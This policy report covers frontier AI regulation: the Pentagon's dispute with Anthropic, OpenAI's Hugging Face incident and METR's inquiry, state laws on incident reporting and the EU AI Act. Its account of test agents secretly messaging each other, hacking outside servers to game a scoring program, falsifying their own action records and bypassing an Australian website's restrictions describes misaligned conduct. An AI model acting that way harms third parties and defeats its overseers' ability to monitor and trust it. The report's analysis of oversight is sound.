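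LawAI concludes that these powers do not add up to a full system for licensing frontier models. Each was designed for another purpose, and the further a president goes beyond that purpose, the more likely a court is to strike the action down.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In February, Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act for the opposite purpose, to force the company to supply its model with fewer restrictions.

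The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

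On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to cooperate. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing even non-military business with it. Governments had publicly used these supply-chain powers only once before, according to Lawfare.

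Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The first statute concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She relied mostly on the government's own conduct. The Pentagon had continued to seek a contract after the ban, and officials were discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work, which made little sense if they feared sabotage.

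The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. He also found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and broke with it only over the contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike.

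The rulings on the two statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. The disagreement about retaliation is harder to reconcile. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of government.

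The Pentagon has a case, because a military cannot depend on a supplier that might withhold a lawful function in a crisis. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. But the Pentagon could have met that need by choosing another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do. A ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and defence contractors is much harder to justify on those grounds.

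The affair shows that officials can use a broad security power against a company they are quarrelling with, and that judges may disagree about whether they did. The evidence that the June export order was a punishment is weaker. The order followed a report from another company, Lutnick withdrew it within three weeks, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. But Anthropic received a legal order while OpenAI received a request. Because the government gave no reasons, nobody outside it can tell how much the earlier dispute mattered.

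### Fast action without published rules

The order against Fable 5 came three days after the model's release, faster than any legislature could have acted. If the bypass had given hundreds of millions of people Mythos's full hacking abilities, even a few days' delay might have been harmful. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to protect both security and American leadership in AI "in just two weeks".

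The department had published no standard for how serious a bypass must be before the government intervenes. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow weaknesses would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can make its safeguards perfect. The letter explained how to apply for a licence but stated no finding that the company could contest. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit produced no ruling on whether the order was legal.

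An emergency order can come before a full explanation if the explanation follows soon afterwards. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that makes the process transparent and fair. Mayer Brown points out that the department could take a smaller step without a new statute by identifying the technical features that worry it and publishing a temporary control on every model that has them. Developers would then know the threshold before release, although the doubts about the department's power over remote access would remain.

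## The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and who investigated it

The June 2026 export controls applied to models that Anthropic had already released. The attack on Hugging Face a month later came from inside OpenAI's research systems, and most of the agents behind it ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test with the reduced safeguards common in such evaluations, and believed it had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later studied the agents' records. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About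 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and agents given one looked for a way to fool the automatic scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the program did not make the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their scores.

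Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure, according to a technical report that OpenAI published in August. The agents also copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

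In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The people in charge of that response had not understood what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted earlier on some of these signals.

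Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert showed that agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's staff stopped the tests, found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised on 20 July that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role the following day.

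The agents stayed active for six days after their attack on Hugging Face ended, and Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew what had happened. A pre-deployment evaluation by AISI or CAISI would not have helped, because the harm occurred during OpenAI's own testing.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the incident, as Fortune (2026) reported. The parties agreed terms on 29 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's announcement.

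The investigators had better access than most outside researchers get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the main message board, and let them question nine of its researchers. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

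OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the agents' unauthorised messages in May and most of the break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreement also limited the review to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how its training had produced the behaviour, or whether its response was adequate. A regulator would want to know all of this before it let such tests resume.

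The investigators also could not question the model that powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long records in six days, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and described deceptive behaviour too charitably, and it could not rule out that they had lied.

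OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. In a footnote, METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that concern about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its findings, and nothing in the later accounts contradicts them, but needing companies' permission for future investigations gives it a reason to be lenient.

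### What a standing investigator could do

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents, can start an investigation without being invited. Congress gave it the power to enter an accident site, inspect records and subpoena witnesses and documents. Airlines must preserve wreckage and recordings for it. Manufacturers lend it the engineers who know the aircraft best, but the board writes the analysis and decides what to publish. It states the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. This helps its independence, because it has no safety rules of its own to defend and can freely criticise the regulator that writes the rules.

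A similar body for AI could have chosen its own dates, asked why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and required OpenAI to make the locked model available under secure conditions. It would also have needed a law requiring developers to keep reliable records, because AI agents, unlike aircraft, might tamper with them. The agents in July researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. The agents seem to have been trying to deceive the scoring program, and only rarely people, but investigators need reliable records in either case.

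METR's method was much faster than the NTSB's. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month but takes one to two years to determine a cause. By then, a frontier developer would have replaced the model several times. A public investigator would probably need to hire people like METR's staff. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

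### Congress, the states and Australia

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, affecting three organisations during cybersecurity tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). Dozens of advocacy groups and academics asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

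In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and asked OpenAI for documents by 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, he relied on METR's findings but complained that METR's investigators could not query the main model. The Democrat Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information about OpenAI's models. Associated Press reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI responded to both senators by saying it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states had also demanded answers.

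Later that month Australia revealed an earlier breach. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test. When a government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and reached non-public files. The government said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal medical data. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August but did not notify Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox for vulnerability reports.

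OpenAI's email informing Australia came 84 days after the breach and 30 days after its discovery. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, and OpenAI apologised on 29 September for its handling of the matter, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Albanese said the government would also investigate that failure. Without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have found out. METR's report could not have revealed the breach, because the breach fell outside the dates OpenAI had set.

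### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. Bonta says OpenAI replied with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and not all of them were cyberattacks.

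Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court under two broad and fairly old bodies of law. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public when it promised strict controls and constant oversight, and that it let agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second, public nuisance law, covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Here the state argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

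Both claims rely heavily on foreseeability. Bonta argues in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed their safeguards and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. The missed warnings of May and June support his argument. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI company has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That is a fair objection to whom the state chose to sue, but it hardly helps OpenAI on foreseeability, because if every major company knew of the problem, OpenAI did too.

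California wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and it wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, would owe $400,000 in total, about the value of the model use METR needed for its review. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum, but the court order and the loss of profits matter more than the penalties.

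No court had ruled on the allegations when reports of the filing appeared. Nuisance may be the harder claim to win, because the attack had one main victim and the state is largely suing over the risk to everyone else. If the claim succeeds, California will have shown that a court can restrain dangerous testing before it causes a disaster.

California also has money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta still sued OpenAI. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, which gives the office some protection from a government that would rather keep the revenue.

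### How far liability can go

At a House hearing on 2 December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours light regulation, made perhaps the best case for relying on existing law. He said that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law can require them to do so with reasonable care. Someone writing a detailed rule would need to understand the next failure in advance, but a court applying that standard does not. The Republican congressman Eric Burlison also doubted that Congress could write rules fast enough to keep up with the technology, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026).

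The standard of care can also rise without a new statute. To win a negligence case, a victim must usually show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) points out that each break-in by an AI agent could make the next one easier to call foreseeable. Developers know their systems better than any regulator and can look for the cheapest effective precaution. Before California sued, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly, expanded its monitoring and delayed some training. Fear of liability may have contributed to these changes, but embarrassment and the prospect of new laws may have too.

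Foreseeability also makes liability weakest against new kinds of accident, which are what worry people most about frontier AI. Criminal law has a similar gap. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI agent breaks in without instructions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain too, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system. Hawley has suggested changing the American statute to make developers criminally liable for their agents' attacks.

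Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can lose, and it can do little about harm that nobody traces to its source. Hugging Face happened to be an AI company with the skill to detect and analyse the attack, whereas the Australian government did not notice when it was breached.

California sued 18 weeks after the attack ended, which is quick for a case of this complexity. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the successor it was preparing when it published its report in August. A final judgment could take years. Santa Clara County filed a public nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2000, and the parties settled in 2019. A judge can impose interim measures much sooner, but only if the state persuades the court that it is likely to win.

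Lawsuits can also discourage the openness that investigators need. California built part of its case on 80 incidents that OpenAI had reported, and a company that had looked less carefully or reported less would have given the state less to use. Laws that require incident reports reduce this problem, but a company can still comply grudgingly. Aviation addresses the problem by separating the inquiry into causes from the question of who pays. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits, but victims can still sue and use the facts its investigators collected.

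## California, New York and Illinois: laws that require disclosure and incident reports

California already had a law on incident reports when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and copy much of California's text. Illinois goes further by requiring the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call this requirement significant in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

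### Which developers the laws cover and what they must publish

The laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats these definitions almost word for word.

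California has planned for this threshold to go out of date. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, starting on 1 January 2027. The department invited public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The company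 must also explain in the framework how it sets its risk thresholds, protects its model weights and decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this in the system card it would have published anyway. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

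The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule on its own, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

No state sets a required level of safety for models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standard and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. But SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework, so policies that were once voluntary are now enforceable. This approach rewards companies for promising little. A developer can also loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30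 days.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. An early version required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. It also required outside audits, but legislators dropped this requirement before the bill reached the governor (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had agreed with legislators to bring it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the rewritten version in March 2026.

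| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
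| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation |
| Developers pay for administration | No | Yes | Yes |

The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents but penalises only the large ones that fail to. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

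### What counts as an incident

A critical safety incident is one of four things. The first is stealing, tampering with or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, if this causes death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no physical harm, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

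The Hugging Face attack did not kill or injure anyone, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so it could meet the definition only as deception. The agents did falsify some records, but mostly to fool the scoring program, and during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. Lawyers could reasonably argue either way. The Australian breach, in which an agent got around a website's restrictions, fits the definition even less well.

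Under SB 53, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to someone's death or injury. By then it would be too late to recover the weights. The law's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition that also covers theft leading to property damage.

Safety investigators in other industries learn a great deal from near misses, which are far more common than disasters. The state laws don't require reports of most near misses. A broader definition of an incident would bring in more reports, many of them trivial, and would require more people to read them.

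### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose a large frontier developer is running an AI agent in its own research systems. The agent escapes its test environment and disrupts a hospital's computers, and two patients are injured because their treatment is delayed. At 9am on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer learns enough to believe that its agent was responsible. This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so the developer has to report it in all three states. Neither California's nor Illinois's law requires the hospital to be in that state.

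| Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Police or another suitable authority, if lives are still in danger | 9am on Tuesday 2 March |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 9am on Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 9am on Thursday 4 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March |

The same short report would meet every state's reporting requirements. It gives the date of the event, a plain description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can correct the report later.

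California's deadline may fall even later. Its 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, while the 72 hours in New York and Illinois start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one occurred. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, sets out New York's wording. If the developer in the example spent nine days confirming that its agent had caused the injuries, it could argue that California's 15 days started only on 10 March, which would move the deadline to 25 March. Such a delay is realistic, since OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

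The public might wait much longer to learn of the incident, since all three states exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws. Each state will publish a yearly summary without company names. The March incident could appear in California's and New York's summaries on 1 January 2028, and in Illinois's first summary a year later. Some secrecy is sensible until a weakness is fixed, but the hospital's patients and other companies running similar agents would depend on officials or the developer to warn them.

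### Whistleblowers and auditors

A state that sees only what companies choose to report needs other sources of information. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

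These rights belong only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises similar protections in Illinois. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the act's ten sections, none of which deals with whistleblowers.

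From 2028, Illinois will also require outside audits. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, without redactions, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no notes. The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has fallen short and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

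This would give an auditor firmer rights than METR had at OpenAI. However, the audit covers whether the developer meets its duties under the act, including following its own framework, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework would pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Even the state has a right only to the redacted report.

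There may also be too few qualified auditors. Critics raised this objection to New York's early bill, and Illinois legislators responded in part to similar concerns. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of trade secrets after hearing from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and others. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028, which gives audit firms more time to hire.

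### The reasoning behind disclosure

Legislators chose disclosure largely because of the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early on weak evidence and acting too late. SB 53 is meant to make this dilemma less severe. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the approach as one in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators use the results to write better rules. A mistaken disclosure rule also does less harm than a mistaken ban, because a legislature can repeal it before any useful model has been kept off the market.

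The approach also has support beyond campaigners for regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

So far, the laws rely much more on trusting companies than on checking what they report. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to enter a company, test a model or demand the data behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate suspected breaches, but this can be slow, as Bonta's complaints about OpenAI's reply to his subpoena show. The definition of an incident is also narrow. A law that mostly collects reports of deaths and injuries will not produce much evidence before the harm it is supposed to prevent. The Carnegie group itself wants California to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents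 and to strengthen the system for evaluating models.

Disclosure helps most if someone is ready to act on it. If a summary showed that a company's internal model could evade monitoring, none of the three laws would let the state order the company to stop using the model. Officials could pass the summary to other agencies or the legislature, or look for a breach of the company's own framework.

### The offices that receive the reports

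California requires companies to send incident reports and risk summaries to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, run by the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to a secure portal for these filings. Members of the public can also report incidents there.

The agency is large but has other priorities. According to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), the governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, with about 80% of the money for a programme that mainly handles grants and disaster funding. Staff who coordinate wildfire responses know how to handle urgent reports, but judging whether a model has deceived its developer takes different skills. The agency has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who had worked on the Carnegie report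 at Oxford. Two other contributors to the report have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, which can pay far more.

California had published little by early December 2026. The state's official tracker, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no yearly incident summary as filed; the first is due on 1 January 2027. Companies file their reports confidentially, so outsiders cannot tell how many the agency has received, if any. The state's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws, so it will not show how well SB 53 works.

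New York will have a dedicated office. Large developers must pay a share of its costs and file disclosure statements every two years. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the office's tasks, which include enforcing the law, setting the fees and writing regulations. The Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements without returning to the legislature, which makes New York's system the easiest to update when the technology changes. Steady fees should help the office hire staff, and the department is used to examining powerful companies because it supervises banks. But bank examiners are no more likely than emergency planners to know how to test an AI model.

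Illinois divides the work between the attorney general and a single agency, the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* compares the arrangements and notes that developers in Illinois will also share the cost. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's addresses and owners, and the agency does not decide whether the model is safe, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence.

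### The federal campaign against state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because preemption generally requires an act of Congress or a federal rule based on one. The order instead set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Government Technology, states that do not comply also risk losing broadband money that Congress had approved for them.

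The order also gave a role to the Federal Trade Commission, whose proposed policy statement rests on the theory that a state law may conflict with the federal ban on deception if it forces an AI model to alter truthful answers. The administration's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado has since rewritten that law, although its governor had asked for changes when he signed it in 2024, long before the order. The theory fits SB 53 poorly because SB 53 regulates what companies disclose, not how models answer.

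New York and Illinois went ahead despite the pressure. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only days after Trump signed his order, according to the National Law Review. Five months later, Illinois passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with Republicans among its sponsors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

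### Whether the state rules conflict

Companies object that they sell the same model everywhere and should not have to follow a different law in every state. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, compared California's law with New York's earlier bill. The threshold for serious harm was 50 deaths or injuries in California and 100 in New York, and the reporting deadlines differed by 12 days. Each difference requires another legal review, and a company trying to contain an incident has to spend time on paperwork.

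The states have removed much of this problem. New York's rewrite adopted California's main definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model across the three states. Dunne (2026) thinks the states coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding audits. The advocacy group Secure AI Project was a sponsor of SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and it also influenced the Illinois amendments. California and Illinois have also barred their own cities and counties from adding rules, for much the same reason that companies want Congress to restrain the states.

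The remaining differences are mostly in how strict the laws are, so a company can comply everywhere by following the strictest version. It can report every incident within 72 hours and use the Illinois audit for all its models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, still calls New York's law another unique state standard, and New York could add to the differences by using its power to write new rules. The industry's better argument is that if companies follow the strictest state everywhere, legislators in Springfield or Albany set rules for people who cannot vote them out. But Congress could end that at any time by passing its own law.

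### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal floor would set minimum duties nationwide and let states add to them, while a ceiling would replace the state rules. State legislators have prepared for federal standards by letting companies meet the incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal rule. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it includes comparable audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York requires copies of the reports. Nothing in the voluntary federal scheme looks equivalent so far, so the option has little practical use.

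The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Obernolte and Trahan, would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports but leave general law and the protection of minors alone, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. The text on Rep. Trahan's office's page, *The FRONTIER Act*, uses many of the same concepts as those laws but relies on licensed private auditors.

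The commentary also identifies a serious drafting problem. The bill doesn't make its ban on state rules depend on the survival of the federal duties that would replace them. If a company persuaded a court that compulsory disclosure violates free speech, the court could strike down the federal duties but leave the ban in place, and neither set of rules would apply. Adding one sentence that makes the ban depend on the federal duties remaining in force could prevent this.

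A similar gap could open if preemption took effect at once, because states would lose their powers while a federal office was still writing rules and licensing auditors. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system was working.

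## The European Union's AI Office: a regulator with legal powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than the state laws by letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents and examine models, and the Commission can then issue orders and impose fines.

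### Duties at two levels

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has some basic duties. The Commission decides which models count mainly by whether training took at least 10²³ computing operations, whether the model can generate text, speech, images or video, and whether it does a wide range of tasks well. A model trained with less computation can still qualify if it shows "significant generality", which the Commission's guidelines don't define (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

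The developer must keep a technical record of how it trained and tested the model, and give that record to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk".

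Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission uses that term for large-scale dangers such as biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the American states' threshold, so the EU covers more models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page explains that the Commission can also classify a model by its abilities, and can amend the threshold itself, which California's officials cannot do.

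The compliance guide *EU AI Act* lists four further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### What the code of practice adds

The Act requires tests that reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify the tests or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, breaks the duties into steps. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer, and its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk.

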